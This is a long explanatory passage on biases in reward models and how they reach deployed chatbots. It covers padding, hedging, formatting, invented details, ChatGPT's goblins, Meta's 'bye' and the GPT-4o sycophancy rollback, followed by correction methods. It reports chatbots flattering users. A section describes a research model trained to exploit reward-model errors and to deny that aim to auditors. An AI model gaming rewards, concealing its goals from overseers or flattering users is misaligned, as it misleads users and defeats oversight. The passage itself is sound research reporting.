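*One Bias After Another*, a 2026 Stanford University study, applies such tests to five reward models. The oldest, from the OpenAssistant project, scores 26.4% on RewardBench 2, hardly better than guessing. It is based on DeBERTa, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it. The other four, three from Skywork's second series of reward models and one from the Allen Institute for AI, are much stronger. One of the Skywork models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-Llama-8B for short), led RewardBench 2 at the time.

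| Reward model | Picks the right solution, normal length | Picks it when padded | Accuracy lost when the right answer sounds unsure | Backs the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
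| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

To test for length bias, the researchers used school arithmetic problems, whose solutions can be lengthened without becoming wrong. They paired a correct solution of about 171 words with an incorrect one of about 184, then had a language model pad the correct one to about 477. The DeBERTa model didn't reliably score the correct solution higher at normal length, but it did so 84% of the time after padding. Padding instead lowered the accuracy of the four newer models by between 7.5 and 25 points, so they more often scored a wrong solution above a right but wordy one. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers of these models had curated their data to remove the older bias toward length.

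The newer models don't seem to penalize length in general, though. On RewardBench 2, all four still tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. When a small language model wrote 64 solutions to each arithmetic problem, length and score were almost unrelated among solutions to the same problem. The models seem to penalize padding, which is reasonable, but a padded right answer shouldn't score below a wrong one.

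The hedging test covers four question sets on arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning. The direct version of an answer begins "The answer is", and the hedged version begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model could reasonably score a direct right answer above a hedged one, but it should score both above any wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a direct one. Hedging the right answer lowered the five models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On arithmetic, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one in about 73% of cases. The three Skywork models scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct one in only 1 to 24% of cases, depending on the question set.

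That test used a single hedging phrase. In a second test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and noted which label the reward model scored highest. Ideally, the model would favour high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on those it can't. The highest correlation between the favoured label and the model's ability to answer was 0.35, and for the DeBERTa model it was zero.

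The order of options listed in a prompt can affect a reward model's accuracy, even though a standard reward model scores one answer at a time. The researchers tested this by moving the correct option from A to B, C and D. According to the paper's summary, accuracy deviated by 2 to 28% across positions. In the detailed results, standard deviations ranged from 0.8 points, for Skywork-Llama-8B on general knowledge, to 27.7, for the DeBERTa model on arithmetic. The largest for a newer model was 17.2. When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on arithmetic differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but its accuracy on a set of mixed reasoning tasks didn't differ. A benchmark that always uses one order, or only one subject, could miss this effect.

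### Siding with a user who is wrong

To test sycophancy, the researchers added a sentence to the user's question, such as "I think the answer is 12." They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest without the added sentence, since deferring to the user can be reasonable when the model doesn't score the correct answer highest on its own. The models still gave the user's wrong answer the higher score in 24 to 63% of cases. Skywork-Llama-8B did so in 31% of cases on average, ranging from 12% on one set of factual questions to 51% on arithmetic.

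Deference to the user explains only part of these results. When the user suggested the right answer, the models should have chosen it every time, since they had already chosen it without the suggestion. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so in 99.6% of cases, but Skywork-Llama-8B did in only 89% and the DeBERTa model in only 60%. Deference can't explain why a model would reject a right answer that the user endorsed. Some models seem to change their choices when the prompt changes, regardless of what was changed, and this instability probably contributes to the sycophancy figures too. It can't explain the results for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which almost always chose the right answer when the user suggested it, but chose a wrong answer more than half the time when the user suggested that instead.

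### Sounding like a particular language model

The study's fifth measurement, the correlation between reward and resemblance to a particular language model, isn't a counterfactual test. The researchers measured an answer's resemblance to each of ten language models like this:

Δs = log P_m(y|x)/bytes(y) − median of the same quantity for the other nine models

Here P_m(y|x) is the probability that language model m assigns to answer y, and dividing by the answer's length in bytes makes models that use different tokens comparable. A high Δs means that the answer is more typical of model m than of the other models. The researchers then correlated Δs with the reward for 4,800 answers from 24 language models.

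The correlations averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in size, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the reward rankings, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Two of the five are built on Llama and one on DeBERTa, so a bias towards a reward model's own family doesn't fully explain this. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to text that resembled Llama 2.

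Differences in answer quality could also explain these correlations, which the researchers describe as contamination of the reward by style. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is weaker than Qwen2.5-7B. If answers that sound like Qwen2.5 are better on average, a perfect reward model would show the same correlations. Separating the effects of style and quality would require answers of equal quality in different models' styles, which are hard to produce.

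### Bold type, lists and emojis

The Oxford researchers' search for longer strings had already found that asterisks around "LOVE" could raise its score more than a better choice of word. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured the same kind of effect in ordinary answers. They collected answers containing a given kind of formatting, removed it, and compared the two versions, with 200 pairs for each kind. These are some of the win rates for the formatted version:

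| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% |

ArmoRM is one of the Oxford ten, and FsfairX is another reward model built on Llama 3. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, favoured every kind of decoration. Of these preferences, the two reward models shared only a strong one for bold text.

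People also favor formatted answers to some extent. In about 50,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, bold type appeared in 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the others, and lists appeared in 38.8% and 31.7%, respectively. Formatted answers may also have had better content, so these figures don't isolate the effect of formatting. But they cast doubt on the assumption that an unbiased judge would pick the formatted answer 50% of the time, since some readers find bold type and lists useful.

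The size of the gap is more informative, and Wang and colleagues measured it for Skywork-Llama-8B. On a broad mix of prompts, bold type raised the score by 0.39 points, which implies that 60% of people would prefer the bolded answer. Emojis lowered the score by 2.2 points, and lists made no difference on average. On requests for how-to guides, however, lists raised the score by 2.3 points, an implied preference of 91%. This is hard to call a fault, because someone who asks how to unblock a sink probably wants numbered steps. It also shows that an average over all requests can hide a strong preference on one kind of request.

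Very little data is enough to make a reward model prefer a format. Zhang and colleagues started from 71,600 preference pairs and removed every example that contained the format they were testing. They then added a few pairs that differed only in format, with the formatted answer preferred, and trained a new reward model on each mixture.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
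|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition amounts to no more than about 100 pairs, and the largest in the table to no more than about 500. The result is less surprising given that the added pairs all favored the formatted answer and nothing else in the data contradicted them. In a real dataset, raters sometimes reject the formatted answer, which would partly offset the effect of a hundred extra pairs. The experiment still shows that a developer can't assume a pattern is harmless because it is rare in the data.

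The 57.5% in the first row comes from a model that had seen no bold type in preference training. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a remaining bias, which might have come from the base model. But with 200 pairs, it is only about two standard errors above 50%.

### Where people and reward models part ways

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses human judgments to decide what a good judge would do, where the tests described so far rely on argument. It covers five features of machine-written text: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers produced 100 pairs of answers and had three people judge every pair. They then compared the majority vote with the scores of four reward models, which were built on Gemma 2 or Llama 3 and all trained on the same Skywork data.

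For example, the jargon version of an answer about exercise says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", while the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure. The vague version lists several benefits in general terms, while the specific version explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority most often on jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs. They disagreed least often on structure, in only about 13% of pairs, and both the models and people strongly favoured lists. The reward models preferred the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the majority on about 41% of the flattery pairs because they often preferred it in different pairs. Language-model judges preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

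Stanford's test found a serious sycophancy problem, while this one found almost none in reward models built on similar base models. The tests measure different things. In one, the user states a wrong answer to a factual question, so a reply that agrees is false. In the other, the user expresses an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy, and the replies differ mainly in how warmly they agree.

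Across all five features, answers with more of the feature tended to get slightly less human approval (a correlation of −0.12) but higher model scores (+0.36). The researchers looked for the source in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The imbalance for jargon is small, and may exist only because expert answers often contained it. A reward model can still learn to score jargon higher, as it can with length. When test answers then add jargon without more expertise, people reject them but the model still scores them higher.

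The overall disagreement of 39.4% somewhat overstates the models' errors. Only three people judged each pair, and another three would sometimes have voted differently, so even a perfect reward model would sometimes disagree with them. This noise would pull the two correlations towards zero, but it wouldn't give them opposite signs. The test was also limited to single questions in English.

### Letting a language model look for biases

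All of these studies began with a list of suspects. Wang and colleagues automated the search for new ones and ran it on Skywork-Llama-8B, the RewardBench 2 leader. They wrote 20 topics, such as dream interpretation and Python debugging, and had a language model generate user prompts for each. The search then goes as follows:

1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
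2. A language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers and proposes features, described in words, that may have raised the score. Its instructions don't mention that the aim is to find biases.
3. Another language model adds each feature to existing answers with as few changes as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picks the better one.
4. The program keeps the features that the reward model favours most and Claude least, asks for variations on them, and returns to step 3.

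A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward and Claude prefers the version without it more than half the time. The search covered about 320 features per topic over five rounds. Seventeen candidates from seven topics remained after further checks with all three rewriting models and a manual review to remove duplicates and harmless features.

Wang and colleagues then tested the 17 on prompts that the search had never used. Ten held up, meaning that they raised the reward and Claude disliked them. Three others raised the reward, but Claude didn't clearly object to them. One of these, ending with "Hope this helps!", added about 0.9 points and left Claude exactly indifferent. Claude disliked two more, but their effect on the reward was unreliable, and the last two failed on both counts. The test was deliberately strict and corrected for the number of candidates, so some of the seven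 that failed may be real biases. A developer using such a search should still expect a sizeable share of its finalists to fail on new data.

The rewriting did well in the researchers' own checks. For 16 of the 17 features, a language model found the feature in at least 92% of the rewritten answers. In another check, at least 95% of each rewriter's edits scored 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing little else. To see what the search might miss, the researchers planted artificial preferences for section headers, lists and openings like "Sure". The search's first step often found the planted preference even when its effect was small compared with random noise. It did worse when nearly all or almost none of the sampled answers had the feature. The success rates are rough because each condition had only ten attempts.

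### Extra spaces and invented facts

One confirmed bias is for triple spaces between words, which the search found by accident. A typo in one sampled answer led to the suggestion that spelling mistakes raised the reward. The search then tried spelling mistakes, repeated words and extra spacing in turn, and only extra spacing raised it. On questions about politics, putting three spaces between words added 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter. Those scores imply that roughly three people in four would prefer the version with extra spaces, but Claude preferred it 2% of the time.

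The effect depends heavily on the topic. It was clearly positive for 11 of the 20 topics, reaching 2.4 points for conspiracy theories, and clearly negative for seven, including Python debugging (−2.2) and work emails (−3.7). Nobody has explained this pattern. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may have little effect on training, because a language model would almost never write triple spaces by itself. Similarly, ".life" outscored "love" in one of the Oxford models, where a minor detail of form also changed the score far too much.

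The bias towards invented facts matters more in practice. In one topic, users asked about plausible events that never happened, and adding a made-up quotation from a named official raised the reward by 1.1 to 1.3 points. The researchers then tested a broader feature, specific false details that aren't obviously wrong. They told the rewriters to keep the answer's length and tone and not to turn a refusal into a reply. The details added 2.5 points on average, an implied preference of 93%, while Claude chose the version with the false details only 16% of the time. A reward model can't look anything up, so it can't directly check whether a quotation is fake, and specific answers are usually better than empty ones.

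Several of the other confirmed biases may share that cause, so the ten confirmed features may reflect fewer than ten separate faults. In the paper's examples, many of the original answers are bare refusals such as "I can't help with that." Adding advice to see a mental health professional, or a description of how people get caught sneaking into concerts, makes the reply fuller. The reward model may be responding to the presence of any text after the refusal, regardless of its content.

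The verdict also comes from Claude rather than from people. Wang and colleagues expect people to agree with it and print examples so that readers can check. The examples are convincing for the triple spaces, but less so for the mental health advice, which some people would welcome and others would find patronising. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), on biases in language-model judges, criticises earlier methods of finding biases for lacking a firm basis in human preferences, and the criticism applies here.

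### How often a plausible explanation is wrong

In a follow-up, *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to name the features behind a reward model's choice between two answers. An explanation passed their test if adding the named feature to the losing answer raised its score and removing it from the winning answer lowered that answer's score. GPT-4o's explanations passed only 35 to 38% of the time. Explainers trained on the results of such tests passed 38 to 48% of the time, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Even the trained explainers failed more often than not, so anyone who reads two answers and guesses why one scored higher should expect to do no better without an experiment.

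From 50 pairs scored by an older reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues drew up a list of six possible biases. Several are familiar, such as padding and overconfident wording. Others are more specific, such as repeating the user's details back to them, or replacing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" with "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%."

One of the six, adding a statement of uncertainty, seems to contradict the Stanford result on hedging. But the example given, "roughly 80–90% confidence", sounds expert, while "I'm not entirely sure" sounds hesitant. The two results also come from different reward models. If both hold, reward models penalize a hesitant tone rather than uncertainty itself, and may even reward uncertainty expressed as a number.

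### What each kind of test can reveal

The one-word search can find biases that nobody had thought to check for, such as a low score for a group's name. But it can't show how reward models score padding, hedging or flattery, because these take at least a sentence.

Full-answer tests use realistic replies and can hold correctness fixed, which makes wrong scores easier to recognise. However, their coverage is poor because each one examines a feature that a person or language model has proposed. The automated search covers more features, but it starts from those already present in the sampled answers, and it confirmed biases in only some of its 20 topics.

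Where word-by-word and full-answer tests overlap, both show that surface form can affect scores far too much. Full-answer tests also weakly support the finding that the base model influences a reward model's biases. Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B share a training pipeline and are about the same size, but padding lowers accuracy by 14 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 7.5 for Skywork-Llama-8B. They favor a user's wrong answer 24% and 31% of the time, respectively. With only one model on each base, chance differences in training could also explain these gaps.

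None of these studies checked whether the Llama-based models' bias towards words like "freedom", or the Gemma-based models' bias towards words like "love", appears in longer answers. This would be hard to check with a counterfactual test, because editing an essay to praise independence instead of friendship changes what the essay claims. The two versions would differ in content, and there is no correct answer to show which score is wrong.

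## Do these biases reach the chatbots people use?

At least some of these biases reach chatbots. OpenAI traced a sudden increase in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward that favoured answers mentioning them, and Meta found that its chatbot said "bye" more often as the weight on one reward model increased. For most other chatbot habits, the link to a reward is weaker or untested.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

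After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company checked the model's verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but a bigger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation.

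Most of ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" came from one setting, a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. It added instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy answers as in others.

The instructions explained part of this. To look for other causes, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher, or whether the signal came from a learned reward model, a language-model judge or something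 else.

Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the high rewards may have been for the playfulness rather than the word. The outcome is much the same either way, because training amplifies whatever goes together with high rewards.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as examples for instruction tuning, which strengthens the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the instruction-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but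 it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

This is good evidence that a reward can spread a particular word through a widely used chatbot. It would be stronger if OpenAI had trained two otherwise identical models, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. The company later removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but its account includes no figures for a model trained after those changes.

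### A reward for hearts

Meta made a similar comparison with a different reward. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and about one message in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart.

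They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on the heart score. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on the heart score | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
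| 0 | 100 | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | 110 | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 2.8% | −16% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model gave many of its high scores to farewells, and the chatbots learned to end conversations. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version. One chatbot replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said "Bye!" turn after turn.

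In this case, a coincidence in people's feedback can be traced through the reward model's scores to a word that the chatbot used almost four times as often. Because the weight was the only planned difference between the versions, the reward is by far the most likely cause of the increase. Han and colleagues report only one model for each weight, though, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Their reward model also learned from reactions to single replies rather than from preference pairs.

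Replies also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length stayed within 2% of the original. The largest gains in hearts were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

### The GPT-4o update

User feedback was also part of OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

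According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, and an update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the user ratings probably added to the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

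A small change in the weights alone can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, the correction leads by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

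OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had become a reward.

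The evidence about the cause is weaker than in Meta's experiment. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* likewise attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports results from removing one change at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

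Sycophancy extends beyond that update. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants preferred and trusted the validating chatbots, even though the advice made them less willing to repair conflicts. A reward based on approval could therefore easily favour such answers, but tests of finished chatbots can't show which stage of training caused the sycophancy.

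### A model trained to exploit reward errors

In the goblin and "bye" cases, the habit that spread tended to earn a higher reward. A model could also learn a more general strategy of doing whatever it believes reward models overrate. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with this aim, trained it to hide the aim, and had four teams of people investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

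They trained it in three stages:

1. The model learned from synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes, however unsuitable, and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The documents credit a fictional Oxford study, unrelated to the two real ones.
2. The researchers generated several answers to each prompt and had a language model count the biases that each answer exploited. They then used DPO to make answers with high counts more likely. This stage covered 46 of the biases and held out five for testing. (The write-up leaves one unaccounted for.)
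3. Further DPO taught the model to deny what it was doing.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five held-out biases more often, although it had never earned a reward for them. But when the researchers fine-tuned the model only on the high-scoring answers, without contrasting them with low-scoring ones, it exploited the trained biases more and the held-out ones less.

The researchers also tested whether the model would exploit a new reward-model bias that it had only read about in a news article in the prompt. It did so only slightly more often than when the article attributed the same preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer, and the difference could be due to chance. In the original model, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, this gap had grown by 11 percentage points over training.

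Automated questioning could get the new model to reveal its aim until the third stage, after which it almost never did. Two indirect methods also failed. One had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other had it complete a description of "the assistant". In the original experiment, these methods had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

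Looking inside the network was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature (a recurring pattern of activity) that switched on at the words where the model exploited a bias. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the hidden aim.

This experiment did not use an actual reward model. The researchers told the language model about the biases and then rewarded it for using them, which ordinary RLHF does not do. The experiment shows that a model can extend what it learns from some reward errors to others it has read about. This could become relevant as papers about real reward models enter pretraining data, but it is not evidence that current chatbots behave this way.

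### Why chatbots say "delve"

Chatbots are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identifies 21 such words from a search of 26.7 million biomedical abstracts. Their use jumped between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and ChatGPT-3.5 used them more than human authors did.

Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially frequent. This counts against the popular theory that the people who rate answers, many of them in countries such as Nigeria, passed on words common in their own English. Juzek and Ward also found no evidence that the training text or the design of the models was responsible. Their tests of whether human feedback was the cause gave mixed results, partly because readers seemed to have become wary of "delve".

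A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared how the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued the same 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained model did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the people who wrote the abstracts did.

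They then tested whether raters prefer such words. They made 30 pairs of short abstracts. Both versions in a pair were written from the same notes, but one used many of the words and the other used few. The participants came from countries like those where AI companies often hire raters. Participants chose the version with more of the words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test assumes that the ratings are independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their second test accounts for repeated ratings by the same person, but it compares the average with 0 instead of 0.5, the average that random choices would give. The observed average is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, which is not significant by the usual standard.

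The 52.4% preference is also small, corresponding to a reward gap of about 0.10 under the Bradley-Terry rule. For that gap to make a word 84 times as common, as happened with "nuanced", β would have to be about 0.02, even if the word accounted for the whole gap. When the version with more of the words contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time. Raters may have contributed to the overuse, but this experiment doesn't show that they caused it.

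The tuned Llama model had also been through instruction tuning, which the two researchers considered an unlikely cause. A later study, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), suggests that this stage matters a great deal. It gave 105 language models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' tree answers, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an older American survey. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

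To see when this uniformity arises, Parikh tested open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. These are the results for the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B:

| Stage | Answers matching the most common answer of the 105 models | "Serendipity" when asked to pick a word |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 23% | 0% |
| Instruction tuning | 54% | 14% |
| DPO | 58% | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 2% |

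Instruction tuning made the largest difference to how typical the answers were in all three model series with copies from every training stage. Some of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions. The pretrained OLMo model already ranked the most common answer above the other leading candidates in 68% of categories. DPO and reinforcement learning added little, and in one series they made the answers slightly less typical.

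This doesn't rule out an influence from rewards, because instruction-tuning data can include answers from earlier models trained with rewards, which is partly how the goblins spread. But a word's popularity among chatbots doesn't by itself show that a reward model favours it. Wu and colleagues reviewed the current models of eight developers in October 2026. They found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest releases and noted that users' complaints can't isolate a cause in training.

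### From a ranked word to a trained chatbot

In 2025, Christian and colleagues at Oxford warned that the distortions they found in reward models' word preferences "risk propagating" to the language models that millions of people use. In the follow-up, they go further and write that the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models shows up in the behaviour of the language models trained with them. They infer this from the ten highest-scoring words in each group. A literature search found no study in which researchers trained a chatbot with one of these reward models and then asked it what the greatest thing ever is.

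Some studies come close to answering this question. Murthy and colleagues trained language models with ArmoRM, one of the ten reward models, but they measured the balance between honesty and kindness. Shapira and colleagues correctly predicted behaviour from a reward model's scores, but the behaviour was sycophancy rather than the use of single words. Meta's researchers studied the rise of a single word, "bye", in a chatbot, but their reward model wasn't one of the ten, and they don't report predicting the rise from its scores.

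If a chatbot answered "freedom", that alone wouldn't show that the bias came from its reward model. Llama already leans more towards "Freedom" than Gemma does, so if a developer builds both the reward model and the chatbot from Llama, the word could come from the chatbot's earlier training, from the reward, or from both. Christian and colleagues cite research showing that the KL penalty can preserve a model's existing biases through RLHF. A reward model built on the same base could strengthen those biases.

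Companies also combine several rewards, as Meta and OpenAI did, so one reward model's bias toward a word may have little effect on the total score. But this protection is unreliable, because changing the weights given to the rewards can strengthen a bias that one of them had been counteracting. OpenAI believes this happened with GPT-4o.

Low scores for the names of social groups would be harder to trace than a preference for "freedom". Users noticed the goblins and the flattery because they appeared in the answers. If a reward model made a chatbot mention a group less often, nobody could tell from a single answer. Meta's chatbot came to ask about half as many follow-up questions, and measuring that drop required comparing rates between versions.

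## Can the biases be removed?

OpenAI could reduce ChatGPT's mentions of goblins by deleting the reward that favoured them. A developer whose main reward model favours padding or flattery can't do the same, because the network that produces the bias also produces the useful part of the score. Researchers have instead tried to correct the preference data, the trained network, the way the network learns, and the form of the reward. Several of these corrections reduce the bias they target, but showing that they improve the trained chatbot is much harder, because the chatbot may learn to exploit another flaw in the reward once the first is removed.

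### Balancing the data

The simplest remedy for length bias is to balance the preference pairs so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. Singhal and colleagues tried this in *A Long Way to Go* (2024). On one dataset, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

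Longer answers often contain more information, so balancing the data also removes evidence about quality. When Bu and colleagues repeated the method in 2025, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, but it failed more than twice as often on prompts for which people wanted the longer answer. A chatbot they trained with it won 25% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and lost 45%. Reinforcement learning had shortened its answers from an average of 198 tokens to 125.

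Careful curation can also overcorrect, as it did with the newer reward models that scored some wrong solutions above correct but wordy ones. Wang, Donoway and Murfet, whose reward model let style outweigh correctness on RM-Bench, tried a finer adjustment by weighting each training pair based on its estimated effect on that benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues point to a side effect on harmless requests, which a chatbot should answer. Accuracy on these fell by 44 points in the easy version of the test, where the right answer also has the richer style. The new weights had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the retrained model leaned towards refusing.

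### Removing a direction from the network

*One Bias After Another* describes a correction for reward models that are already trained. The correction changes the hidden representation that the head turns into a score. If a feature such as hedging shifts that representation in a consistent direction, a developer can find that direction and remove it.

To find it, the researchers used pairs of answers that differ mainly in that feature, such as the direct and hedged wordings from their bias test, or a correct solution and its padded version. They then averaged the representations on each side and took the difference:

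p = mean of h with the feature − mean of h without it

After scaling p to length 1, they subtracted the part of each new answer's representation that lies along it:

h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

The number α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, nothing along p remains.

In the miniature reward model used earlier, the weights are (1, 0.5, 1). Answer A has the representation (0.5, −1, 2) and scores 2.0, and answer B has (1.5, 0, −1) and scores 0.5. Suppose padding affects only the third number, so that p = (0, 0, 1). The correction sets that number to zero in both answers, so A now scores 0 and B scores 1.5. This is an improvement if the third number reflected only padding, but a loss if it also reflected useful detail.

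When the head is a plain weighted sum, a full correction is equivalent to changing the weights once, from u to u − (u · p)p. The method therefore needs no retraining and adds almost no computation to scoring an answer. To avoid subtracting any shared part twice when removing several biases, the researchers first made the directions perpendicular to each other.

### What the projection fixed

The length correction narrowed the gap between accuracy on normal and padded solutions without lowering accuracy at normal length. It also carried over to RewardBench 2, although the researchers had found the direction using only arithmetic problems. On that benchmark, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa model, which favoured long answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalised padding, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, so judging by the correlation alone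 would wrongly suggest that the correction had made the newer model worse.

With the hedging correction, all five reward models still scored direct wording higher on questions they had ranked correctly, but now scored hedged wording higher on questions they had ranked wrongly. The correction for answer position reduced the variation between positions in three of the five models.

The best correction strength differs between models. In the test with labels of low, medium and high confidence, a full correction raised the correlation between the favoured label and the model's ability to answer from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. The same correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, probably because it removed real information about confidence along with the bias. A half-strength correction left that model's correlation almost unchanged.

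Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all three corrections combined. The researchers describe the corrected models as no worse than the originals, but their statistical test allowed for a drop of up to five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The measured drop of 0.8 points is therefore better evidence than the test result that the corrections did little harm to accuracy.

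The improvement in a system's final answers is also modest. When the reward models each picked the best of 64 solutions to arithmetic problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. In the individual results reported by Lamparth and colleagues, the gain came almost entirely from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points. On general requests, a comparison that adjusts for length favoured the corrected model's picks for four of the five models. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, they won only 46.2% of the time.

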